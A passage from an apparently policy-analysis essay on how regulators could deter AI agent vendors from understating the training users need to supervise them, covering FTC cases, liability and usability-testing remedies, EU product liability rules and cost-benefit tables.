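- Workado advertised 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. According to the FTC, a test on general writing put it at 53%.
- accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its software could make any website meet accessibility standards.
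- Evolv sold AI-based weapons scanners to schools. The FTC challenged its claims about accuracy and about how much labour the scanners would save. Under the settlement, some schools could cancel their contracts.

None of these cases, nor those against Intuitive and Tesla, depended on a claim that users needed no training. The Evolv case comes closest among the FTC's, because the promised savings depended on how many people had to run the scanners and deal with false alarms. Its remedy would also suit a case in which a vendor understated the training users need, because a vendor that has to release customers from their contracts loses the revenue it gained by making the claim.

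The FTC could apply the same rule to an AI vendor that advertised that people could safely supervise its agent without training. The vendor would need evidence that untrained users can do this, and a survey showing that they liked the product would not be enough. But the vendors of the main office agents don't make that claim. They advertise that a user can start "in minutes" or that a team stays "in control", so the agency would have to show that buyers reasonably understood such phrases as a promise about supervision.

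### Comparing the remedies

The available remedies differ in whether they affect the extra margin a vendor earns by understating how much training users need, its chance of getting caught, or the loss it would then face.

| Remedy | How it changes the vendor's incentive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verified claims | Makes a false figure easier to expose | The vendor can avoid giving a figure |
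| Liability | Raises the loss after discovery | Victims may never trace the damage to poor supervision |
| Mandatory training | Stops a low figure from winning the sale | The vendor gains by influencing whoever sets the minimum |
| Tested usability | Rewards a vendor that makes supervision easier | Small tests miss uncommon mistakes |

Small penalties are a weak deterrent when discovery is unlikely. At a 10% chance of discovery, a payment the size of DoNotPay's would deter only a vendor that stood to gain less than $19,300. A verdict the size of the Miami one would have an expected cost of $24.3 million, about twice what the vendor with 1,000 customers in the earlier example gained each year by understating the training need. But the Miami jury was responding to a death. Most failures of office agents result in lost money or data, and a buyer may settle quietly or blame its own employee.

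The EU is widening liability for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim compensation from the makers of defective software, including AI, without proving negligence. Courts can consider how the maker presented the product and what instructions it gave. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but a company can't claim for its own lost business files.

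Medical devices offer a good precedent for usability testing. In 2016 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers test at least 15 people from each main group of users and give them the same training real users would get. To follow this guidance, a manufacturer that plans to sell a device without training has to test untrained people. A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing a dangerous mistake that one in ten users would make, but only a 14% chance if one in 100 would make it.

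A vendor of AI agents could plant errors in a test and report how many of the errors people caught with no training, with two hours and with ten. A vendor with a well-designed product would benefit from publishing the result. Vendors would need to repeat the tests after major updates, and a start-up could not easily pay for a study with 1,000 participants. A test with a few dozen people would be cheaper and would still expose a very bad product.

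The main objection to mandatory training, besides its cost, is that it can become a formality. An employer can make everyone click through a course and keep the certificates, even if no one catches more errors. Legal duties to provide human oversight can become a formality too. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter warned that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is looking over the system.

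The researcher Ben Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes his proposal as requiring an organisation to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, subject to democratic review. Green was writing about governments, and democratic review is unlikely to suit a private firm's invoice software. But a firm could still be required to show that its reviewers catch errors before it counts their approval as a safeguard, a requirement that would be harder to meet with a certificate.

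Training requirements can also slow the adoption of useful products. In the earlier purchase example, the firm would refuse to buy if ten hours of training were compulsory. Whether that is a bad result depends on how much damage the training would prevent. The table below shows the gains and losses for everyone affected, including the vendor and outsiders, assuming that the agent costs $60,000 a year to provide and that training prevents all the damage.

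| Yearly damage without training | Overall result without training | Overall result with training |
|---|---|---|
| $350,000 | $10,000 loss | $40,000 gain |
| $100,000 | $240,000 gain | $40,000 gain |

A training requirement prevents a harmful deployment if the damage would be $350,000, and the vendor can still win the sale by cutting its price. If the damage would be $100,000, the same requirement wastes $200,000. The EU responds sensibly to this problem by reserving strict duties for high-risk uses, but it sorts systems mainly by purpose. An agent with permission to delete a company's files can do more damage while tidying folders than while ranking a few job applicants, but only ranking applicants is on the EU's high-risk list.
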